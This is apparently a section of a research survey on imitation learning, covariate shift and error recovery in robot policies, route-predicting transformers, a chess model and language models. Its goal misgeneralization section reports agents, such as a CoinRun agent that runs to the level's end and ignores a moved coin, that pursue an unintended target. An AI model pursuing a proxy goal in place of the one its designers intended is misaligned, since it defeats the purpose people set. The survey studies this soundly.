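Another complication in comparing this kind of training with ordinary cloning is that the two can differ in which teacher behavior reaches the student, as well as in which states the student trains on, as *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out. Cloning often uses only the teacher's successful runs, whereas a student that asks for advice in its own states receives everything the teacher does there, good or bad.

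How a policy imitates its teacher can also affect its success, even when it trains in states it reached itself. On one two-armed task, Zhong and colleagues compared three ways of matching the teacher in such states. Copying only the teacher's most likely action, as basic DAgger does, gave the lowest final success. Matching the teacher's full range of actions made success fall by more than half early in training. The best method let the student settle on any of the teacher's likely actions.

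Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept the imitation loss fixed and changed where the states came from. Like diffusion policies, theirs refine random noise into actions through a series of drafts, and the teacher corrects every draft. The researchers could therefore choose separately whose runs supplied the camera images and whose drafts the teacher corrected. These are the success rates in percent on 40 LIBERO tasks:

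| Source of camera images | Teacher's drafts | Student's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's runs | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Student's runs | 63.4 | 75.7 |

Using the student's runs improved results by 7 points when the teacher corrected the student's drafts, but worsened them by 6 when the teacher corrected its own drafts. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the pattern did not hold on another set of 50 shorter tasks. Still, the difference suggests that relabeling PPO's states might not be enough to give a clone PPO's robustness, even if coverage is the main cause of the gap.

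### Reward without recovery

If reward alone taught recovery, it should also help a policy that starts as a good clone. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) reproduced Liu and colleagues' experiment and tried several ways of combining cloning with reward training. "Changed execution" covers the tests with new positions, new arm poses and moved objects. Success rates are in percent.

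| Training | Normal conditions | Changed execution |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 82 | 46 |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75 | 67 |
| PPO starting from the clone, 1 million steps | 87 | 51 |
| PPO with a cloning loss on the demonstrations, 1 million steps | 91 | 74 |
| PPO with an early penalty for departing from the clone, 1 million steps | 93 | 79 |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92 | 82 |

The original gap between the clone and PPO also appeared in their results. Their clone trained for less time, on only 2,000 demonstrations, and still did better than the published one, which averaged 40% on the same three kinds of change. It was 36 points behind PPO.

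Learning from reward did not reliably produce recovery. A million steps of reward training improved the clone by only five points under changed execution. After the same number of steps, plain PPO was worse in normal conditions but 16 points better under changed execution. One possible reason is that the clone rarely missed during reward training, so it may have had less practice at recovering than plain PPO. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest instead that the small set of parameters they were training had become harder to change after fitting the demonstrations. They didn't report which states each policy visited, and they ran some versions only once.

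The best combination also started with an untrained learner and used the finished clone as a guide. Training penalized the learner for departing from the clone's choices in the states the learner reached. This penalty shrank to zero by step 300,000, and the learner then trained on reward alone. After half as much practice as ordinary PPO, it came close to PPO's results.

In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) left a VLA unchanged and instead trained its planner, a language model with 9 billion parameters that calls on the VLA's skills, checks the results and decides what to do next. On LIBERO tasks with swapped objects or changed instructions, the untrained planner succeeded 18.1% of the time. Training it to copy a larger planner's successful runs raised this to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.0%. When the robot started in an unusual pose, the corresponding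 success rates were 20.5%, 70.6% and 75.2%.

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement here, although it came first and so had more room to raise success. A successful run by a planner of this kind can include a failed skill and a second attempt, unlike a motion planner's smooth path, so copying such runs can teach recovery. Reinforcement learning also helped in a second system, where the planner wrote control code. Imitation raised success there from 2.7% to 18.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.5%, above the 20.3% of the planner that the policy had copied.

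### What better demonstrations can do

Language model researchers have had a similar argument, often under the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that the usual comparison gives RL more data. In their setup, RL trained on eight attempted answers to each math problem, while SFT trained on one correct answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary SFT did worse.

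Giving supervised fine-tuning (SFT) about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, removed most of the difference between the two methods. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning, removed the rest. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect answers helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 10% of its data came from a larger model and 90% from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

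Another model then labeled the solution method in each answer. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often, and successfully, on the new tasks. A proof in a simplified mathematical model also shows that SFT generalizes to methods that are common enough in its data and fails on ones that are too rare.

This supports the coverage explanation, but much of the best data came from a model that had already trained on rewards, so the reward influenced which answers SFT could copy. The experiment shows that a policy can generalize as well as a reward-trained one without training on a reward itself, but not that the data would have been as good if no model had trained on rewards. Written reasoning also differs from moving a robot arm, where a mistake physically changes the scene.

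*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT could match or beat reinforcement learning when the training data included varied instructions and worked reasoning. For models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that better selection of training examples was enough for SFT to overtake reinforcement learning on unfamiliar data. These findings, along with PPO's weak results when it started from a clone, make coverage the likelier explanation for most of the robot gap, but nobody has yet tested this with equal coverage on the robot task.

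### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

A policy can also keep its skills in a changed situation but use them to reach the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. During training, the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

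The reward was correct, and the levels were varied enough for the agent to learn to play well. But getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, just as the door rule and the east rule give the same move in every cell of the corridor.

It's less clear that the agent was seeking a result. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. This fits a rule like "go right and avoid obstacles" better than a goal of reaching the end wall. Their maze experiment is better evidence that an agent was seeking a target. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere. Routes through a maze often lead away from the corner for a while, so moving in a fixed direction would not have been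 enough to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to example paths on a grid. A path that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. The probability was only 7% for a path that followed a memorized route and got stuck when the starting point changed. Moving the goal tests which location the policy is trying to reach, while changing the start tests whether it can still reach a useful location at all.

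*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later reproduced the CoinRun result, and *CoinRun* (2023) measured how little the coin mattered to the trained agent's behavior. An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it 55.5% of the time. The trained agent got the coin only 3.6 percentage points more often, and that difference could come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In the 2022 replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that rare exceptions may not always be enough, because if the coin is almost always at the end, running to the end earns nearly the highest possible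 average reward. It proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

Reward-trained agents can also have consistent preferences among things they never had to choose between in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color, then trained most of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

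A recovery test cannot distinguish a wrong target from the right one if both are in the same place. If something knocked the CoinRun agent backward in an ordinary level, it would presumably run right again and get the coin. An observer could easily conclude that it wanted the coin. Moving the coin during the same run would reveal the mistake.

Liu and colleagues' robot tests include a partial check of this kind. With two unfamiliar objects on the table, the reward-trained policy grasped the one named in the instruction in 75% of runs, compared with 66% for the cloned policy. A policy that always grasped one of the two at random would pick the right one in 50% of runs. Nothing moved during these runs, and the runs with movement had only one object. A stricter test would move the named object away mid-reach and leave the other one close to the gripper.

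## Detours in a model trained on taxi routes

A model that gives driving directions is easier to study than robots and game-playing agents because its destination is part of its input, so observers don't have to infer from its behavior which result it is heading for. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained such models purely by imitation and then forced them off their routes. Two years later, other researchers examined the internals of one of these models and came to a different view of why it failed.

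### Learning Manhattan one turn at a time

Vafa and colleagues used records of real taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast", and an end marker. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, only to predict the next item in the list. This is behavior cloning in which the state is the ride so far and the action is the next turn. The models never receive the map or the taxi's current position, so they have to infer the position from the origin and the turns since.

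The researchers trained separate models on three kinds of route:

- **Shortest paths.** A route-finding program computes the shortest route for each taxi ride, which gives 2.9 million routes.
- **Noisy shortest paths.** The program does the same after adding random delays to the streets, as if traffic varied. This gives 31 million routes.
- **Random walks.** The taxi starts at a random intersection and makes between 3 and 100 random moves. The listed destination is simply the place where the walk stopped. There are 91 million of these.

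The models then gave directions for pairs of origins and destinations that were not in their training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, meaning they followed real streets and ended at the destination. For the shortest-path model, 97% of routes were also the shortest possible.

### One wrong turn

In the detour test, the experimenters have a fixed chance of replacing the model's turn with another one at every move. A random detour is any legal turn, and an adversarial detour is the legal turn that the model rated least likely. The forced turn goes into the record of the ride, so the model has the information it needs to adjust. Vafa and colleagues always left the taxi a way to reach the destination within 100 moves. Every street stayed open, so a detour is more like pushing the taxi off course than blocking its way, although MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative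 AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes the detours as closed streets.

The table gives the percentage of valid routes, with random detours first and adversarial detours second.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 / 66 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 / 64 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
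| Random walks | 99 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 74 / 51 |

At a detour rate of 1%, roughly 68% of rides would have no detour, since the shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves and 0.99 to the power of 38 is 0.68. The shortest-path model completed 69% and 66% of its rides, so it seems to have recovered from hardly any detours, even when a ride had only one. This estimate is rough, because routes vary in length and the published rates have standard errors of about five points. But *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 69.2%, from 1,000 trials in which every detour differed from the model's first choice. Changing the training objective helped much less than changing the training routes. Predicting eight turns ahead instead of one raised the completion rate only to 71.6%, and the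 best variant reached 73.3%.

### Why random walks helped

A shortest-path route almost never includes a turn away from the destination, so the training data contain almost no examples of what to do after one. Random walks often go the wrong way and still finish at the listed destination. MIT's account suggests that the random-walk model did better because it saw a wider variety of next steps.

The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. With random detours on 10% of moves, a model trained on championship games completed a legal game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained on randomly generated games.

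Model size and the amount of training data can't be the main reason the random-walk model handled detours better than the shortest-path model, although it was much larger and trained on far more data. The noisy-path model was as large as the random-walk model and processed more data in total, because it made five passes through its routes, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model. This agrees with the robot experiments, where broader practice was the likelier cause of better recovery. The random-walk model's success is therefore limited evidence about goals, since its demonstrations contain a random legal turn at every step and an occasional forced turn was nothing new.

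Vafa and colleagues concluded that even this model was "very far from recovering the true street map". A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, but the random-walk model did so only half the time. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, they had to add streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They got a map much closer to the real one from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa compared the model's incoherence to getting one map when turning right and a completely different one when turning left. On this view, the model fails on detours because its map is wrong.

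Some of the failure came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. When random detours replaced 75% of moves, the smaller model completed 85% of routes, while the original completed 74%. Also training the smaller model to predict its own next internal state raised its completion rate to 95%.

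### A map inside the model

A model could produce bad routes because its map is wrong or because it loses its place on a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tried to find out which was true of the original random-walk model. They worked with its internal activity, which at each of the model's 48 layers is a list of 1,600 numbers. Their main test had three steps:

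1. For each intersection, they averaged the activity over many training rides at the moment the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection its own vector.
2. They used the averages to read the taxi's position in new rides, by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. The answer was right 99.7% of the time.
3. They changed the position the model was using. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its destination, and intersection Y is also one move away but requires a different turn. They subtracted X's vector from the activity and added Y's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from Y. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the vectors of random intersections.

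The third step shows that the model uses the position information, which the second step alone could not. The model also contained a largely accurate map of the streets, even though it had produced the impossible one. Given the model's activity at an intersection and a possible turn, simple probes identified the next intersection 89% of the time, even for starting points left out of the probes' training.

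### The goal compass

Knowing which turns are legal doesn't get a taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues therefore looked for information about the direction of travel. They sorted moments from training rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination, after removing the average activity for each intersection. With μ_b for the average activity in group b and θ_b for that group's bearing, they computed two vectors:

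v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b)·μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b)·μ_b

These two vectors define a plane, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass. The angle of the current activity in this plane gave the bearing to the destination with a median error of 18 degrees on new rides.

To test whether the compass affects the route, they set the needle to a chosen bearing before each move and allowed only legal turns. After up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall course was typically within 18 degrees of the chosen bearing. They then removed the compass by deleting only the part of the activity that lies in the plane. The table gives the percentage of rides that reached the destination.

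| Distance to destination | With compass | Without compass |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100 | 68 |
| 7–11 moves | 100 | 54 |
| 12–17 moves | 99 | 38 |
| 18–32 moves | 94 | 23 |

Without the compass, the street map still allowed at least 99.5% of the taxi's moves at every distance, but the taxi wandered. When a random plane of the same size was deleted instead, 94% of trips to the most distant destinations still arrived, so the damage was specific to the compass.

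### Where the illegal moves come from

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the hardest detour test, with adversarial detours at 75% of moves, on 10,000 new pairs of origins and destinations. The model stopped at the destination in 63.6% of rides, compared with 51% in Vafa and colleagues' much smaller sample. It made an illegal move in 25.6% of rides and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%.

Most of the illegal moves happened because the model represented the taxi's position incorrectly. It represents about 4,500 intersections as vectors in 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in only 244, so the vectors overlap. Usually the true intersection's signal is strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. When that signal weakens and background noise rises, another intersection's vector can become the most active, and the model may output a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is.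 Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar vectors.

A single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than a turn the model chose itself. The harm came from repeated forcing, which left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride. In 32% of states in the detour test, the taxi had made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go, compared with only 0.4% of states in ordinary rides. The model was outside its training data, as a clone is after its own mistakes, but here mostly because of the turns the experimenters forced.

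Two kinds of repair support this diagnosis. When the researchers strengthened the true position signal or removed the noise just before an illegal move, the probability of an illegal move fell in every category of failure, while random edits of the same size reduced it by at most 9%. When the researchers added the correct intersection's vector after every move in 1,000 detour rides, the share of rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

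That second repair eliminated only about a quarter of the failures. The edit may have been too weak to restore the position fully, but some failures have another cause. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, a separate signal makes the model stop. Loss of position therefore explains the illegal moves well, but it explains less completely why rides fail to reach their destination.

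The test's rule for detours may also explain some of the successes. It permits only detours that leave enough moves to reach the destination, so as the remaining moves run out, it increasingly prevents detours that send the taxi farther away. Running the test with a controller that picks legal turns at random would show how much the rule contributes to the taxi's recovery.

### A working compass and almost no recovery

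The models trained on shortest paths also have a goal compass. Beckmann and colleagues compared how far each model's course strayed from the bearing they set, how many intersections they could reliably read from its activity, and how often it survived adversarial detours on 75% of its moves.

| Training routes | Median steering error | Intersections read reliably | Arrivals with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
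| Shortest paths | 25.8° | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 23.2° | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 18.1° | 99.6% | 63.1% |

If a needle had no influence on the route, the error would be about 90 degrees, so all three compasses work. The first two models differ from the third mainly in that they represent position less well.

The same gap appears within the training of a single model. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and tested it during training. After 10,000 of 300,000 updates, its steering error was 19.4 degrees, barely worse than the final 18.3. But it reached its destination in only 29% of detour rides, compared with 77% at the end of training. Over the same period, the share of intersections the researchers could read reliably rose from 71% to nearly 100%.

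A purely imitative model can thus use a representation of its destination and still fail after almost every disturbance, so failure doesn't show that a model represents no goal. Someone who saw only the shortest-path model's detour results might conclude that it was replaying memorized routes, and might conclude the same about a model with no representation of its destination. The shortest-path model's inability to recover hid its goal-directedness, and researchers had to intervene inside the network to find it.

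Scoring adds to the problem, because one illegal move ends the ride and counts as a complete failure, even though the move can be in the right direction. On artificial street networks, *Toward Consistent World Models* found that training models to predict further ahead made them slightly more likely to choose "illegal shortcuts", which head toward a later point on the route without following a street. Recording the direction of each illegal move would help distinguish a model that has lost track of its position from one that is not using the destination.

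### Does a compass amount to outcome-seeking?

The random-walk model comes close to outcome-seeking in some ways. Its compass gives the bearing from the taxi's current position to the destination, so the bearing updates after a forced turn. Without the compass, the model mostly fails to reach distant destinations. Memorized routes can't explain the model's arrivals, since the pairs of origins and destinations were new.

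But a model can follow a bearing without planning a route. A taxi that only followed its compass would tend to take a street that heads straight for the destination and then dead-ends, while an agent that compared where different routes lead would avoid it. The compass experiments don't show which the model would do.

The random walks also make it hard to call the destination the model's goal, because the walker being copied had no goal. It turned at random, and the researchers labeled its stopping place afterwards. A compass is still useful for predicting such a walk. Let P(D | v) be the chance that a walk now at intersection v will end at D. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a walk known to end at D goes next to v′ is

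P(v′ | v, D) = P(v′ | v) · P(D | v′) / P(D | v)

The walker takes each exit equally often, so the prediction depends on how likely the walk is to end at D from each neighboring intersection. If that chance is 3% through one exit and 1% through the other, a perfect predictor gives the first exit a 75% probability. The predictor appears to prefer turns that lead to D, although it is only predicting the turns in walks that happened to end there.

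The model's routes fit this account. They wander like the walks in its training data, and those that reach the destination are on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Beckmann and colleagues found a single vector that controls the wandering. Subtracting it reduced the average to 1.26 times the shortest path, so the model could already travel much more directly than it normally does. Wandering is not a fault if only arrival matters, and the edit lowered the share of rides ending at the destination from 94.7% to 88.6%. But when a typical route and a direct one differ, the model takes the typical one by default.

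The destination also comes from the prompt. Replacing one item in the input gives the taxi a new destination, which has no further role once the ride is over. The compass is best described as a skill for steering toward whatever destination someone supplies. This skill goes beyond reproducing trajectories, and it shows that imitation alone can teach a model to steer this way when knowing the destination helps predict the demonstrations. It gives little reason to think that the model would pursue a destination nobody had given it.

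### Chess after 20 random moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next character in records of 16 million human chess games. The model received neither the rules nor a reward for winning, but 99.8% of its moves were legal, and probes could identify the contents of each square from its activity with 99.6% accuracy.

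From the normal starting position, the model scored 69.6% over 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Unfamiliar positions alone explain this drop poorly, because ordinary games also reach positions outside the training data, and in a sample of 100, every game had done so by the tenth turn. If the random moves damaged both sides about equally, they should have pulled the score toward 50%, not far below it.

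Karvonen suggests that the model was imitating weak players. A record that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between beginners, and the most likely next move in such a game is a bad one. A probe trained to estimate the players' skill from the model's activations classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill.

To test this explanation, Karvonen computed the difference between the model's average activity in games by strong players and in games by weak players, then added that difference to the model's activity during play. The score after random moves rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, which recovers half of the loss. The same edit raised the score from the normal start only from 69.6% to 72.3%, so the edit wasn't just making the model better at chess. The other half of the loss could come from the strange positions themselves or from an imperfect edit.

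The chess result is better evidence against outcome-seeking than the taxi failures, which occurred because the model lost the information it needed to follow the streets. The chess model could play considerably better from the disturbed positions, but by default it matched the apparent skill of the players in the game record. An agent trying to win would have used all its skill, however badly the game had begun.

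## Language models after their own mistakes

Karvonen's chess model played worse after random moves partly because it continued the kind of game it seemed to be in. Models that write text or operate software run a similar risk. A language model is trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself, so any mistake becomes part of its next input. Language agents are models that act through tools or websites. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, describe the usual training of these agents as behavior cloning that suffers from covariate shift.

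The training text also contains few recoveries. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that people who notice an error while writing an article delete it, so readers see neither the error nor the correction. ALVINN's training data had the same gap because its driver stayed in the middle of the road. A language model can't delete what it has written, but it can write "that's wrong" and continue. In a purely written task, a good writer could repair most errors in a few words, which makes the recoverability constant u small. As in the two-state task, we can't infer from a small u whether the model will make the repair.

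### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it receives a word and has to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

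If a model is right with probability p on every turn and never repairs an error, it has an even chance of getting through

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

turns without a mistake. This is 69 turns for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, was almost always right on its first turn, but its chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns was getting worse as the task went on.

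The cause could have been the growing length of the input or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so a wrong total didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

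Larger models coped better with long inputs but were no less prone to self-conditioning. The models may be completing their input in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Larger models are better at this kind of completion. If this explanation is right, the models are doing what they were trained to do, as the chess model was.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim more for success than for likely continuations. Or earlier turns may influence them less, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the input and their new reasoning doesn't refer to previous answers. Removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason first, which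 supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the result doesn't show that the models learned to repair their mistakes.

### A count that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

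Over 20 runs, the chance of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Errors in copying and adding changed little, though Serval could not rule out a modest increase. The count was correct on all 8,000 steps.

Errors in identifying duplicates rose for two reasons. The model often missed duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can occur only late in a run. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. It did not get worse at spotting duplicates of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier. These differences would not be visible in a single success rate for the whole task.

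In a follow-up with runs of 200 records, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers about halfway through each run. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later, although its earlier, correct answers were still in the input. When an exact reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

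In the two-state task's terms, the model's chances of leaving the path and of returning to it were both close to zero. Its count was perfect on ordinary runs, so those runs could not show that it would fail to correct a wrong count. But inserting irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run, and it rarely recovered.

### The same error in someone else's words

Failing to correct an error may mean that the model can't see what is wrong, or that it could but doesn't check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these by presenting each error in two ways. In one version, a user's message contains the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the same words appear at the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues. The blind spot is

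1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The test used trivial questions, school math problems with planted errors, and real errors taken from other models' solutions. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering.

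Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B was already able to fix most of these errors, since adding "Wait" raised the rate at which it reached the right answer after an error in its own text from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it achieved in reasoning mode.

The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use, because most of the errors were planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When a user's message contained the same errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have been unable to catch the rest. The two versions of the test also differ in more than who appears to have made the error. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after writing its own answer.

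Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains none of the words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 of them in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of those examples were about math, but the model got better at correcting math errors, so it had probably learned to check for errors in general.

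### What happens inside the model

In the 2026 revision of the paper, Tsui also looks for a mechanism. In two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tsui recorded the internal activity at the last token of each error and averaged how it differed between the two versions of the test. The result is a direction in the model's activity that distinguishes errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's. Shifting the activity toward the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, and a direction computed from one set of problems worked on the others. Shifts of the same size in random directions generally had little effect.

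The word "Wait" barely changes the model's activity along this direction, so it must trigger corrections through some other mechanism. Tsui suspects the model learned in pretraining that such words tend to come before a second look.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory instead. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ, which measures how much the network magnifies a disturbance, is at least 1. They claim that a word like "Wait" then triggers a correction if the word's strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But their derivation arrives at the opposite condition, that the strength must be below this value, and then reverses the inequality. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever there is a blind spot, so any word with an effect should work perfectly, but Tsui found that "But"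 and "However" work less well than "Wait".

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal activity in the middle of an answer to drive it off topic. The model sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the question. In those cases, a set of internal features was 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary answers. The features were still twice as active as normal after the correction, possibly because the model was still counteracting the steering. This is closer to the corridor test than planted text is, since the experimenter displaces the model itself, but the model may have learned to return to the topic from examples of people correcting themselves.

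### Training on mistakes and their repairs

Ye and colleagues tested directly whether training on examples of correction helps. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated math problems in which each quantity depends on others. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. A program inserted this mistake at random into some of the training solutions, followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

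All the models trained on the same amount of text, so those trained on mistakes had fewer problems to learn from, but they still did better. On the hardest problems of one set, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free solutions to 94% when the program inserted a mistake at half the steps.

A language model trained on solutions with mistakes at 20% of the steps made few mistakes itself, going back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. The right step was still the most likely one at each point, so the model usually chose it. This differs from HalfCheetah, where cloning noisy actions was catastrophic. Ye and colleagues found that excluding the mistakes from the language model's training loss made little difference.

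Mistakes were much easier to detect than to repair. Even in models trained on error-free solutions, a small probe of the internal activity could detect with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But using the probe to send the model back for another try raised accuracy on the same hard problems only from 78% to 80%. Retraining the whole network taught the models to correct mistakes, but LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters, did not.

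Tsui also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama, and succeeded. The most likely reason for the difference is that Llama could already fix many of the same errors when a user made them, so it only had to learn when to use that skill, whereas Ye and colleagues' models had not been trained on any corrections before fine-tuning.

### Learning from the results of wrong actions

A written solution can show both a mistake and its repair, but an agent on a website has to find out what a wrong click does. In Zhang and colleagues' "early experience" method, the agent starts from each state in the expert's demonstrations, tries several actions the expert did not take, and records what happens, without receiving any reward. For example, entering an invalid date in a booking form produces an error message.

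The agent can learn from these records in two ways. It can learn to predict the result of each action, then train on the demonstrations as usual. Or it can compare the result of its own action with the result of the expert's, write an explanation of why the expert's was better, and train on that explanation together with the expert's action.

Both methods beat ordinary cloning in all eight test environments, for three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a simulated shopping site, learning to predict results raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On travel planning, explanations raised the largest model's success rate from 17.2% to 32.2%. On realistic websites, success rates started very low and rose only a few points. Seeing the real results seems to matter, because when a model explained the expert's actions without seeing those results, its success rate on the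 shopping site fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

The method doesn't teach recovery directly. The agent sees where a wrong action leads, but unlike in DAgger, no expert shows it what to do next. Zhang and colleagues still report gains in unfamiliar conditions too. In a text-based household simulator, the largest model's success rate in unfamiliar settings rose from 63.3% to 78.1%.

### Copied corrections and rewarded ones

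Reinforcement learning also makes a model practice on its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues trace its use for this purpose to 2015, when Ranzato and colleagues proposed it so that a language model would respond to errors in its earlier output by correcting them instead of making more. The methods differ in where the mistakes come from and what the model learns from:

| Training | Source of the mistakes | What the model learns from |
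|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes | A program | The correct step that follows |
| Early experience | The model, one step from the expert's path | The result of the action, and the expert's choice |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own answers | A teacher's probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | Whether the attempt succeeded |

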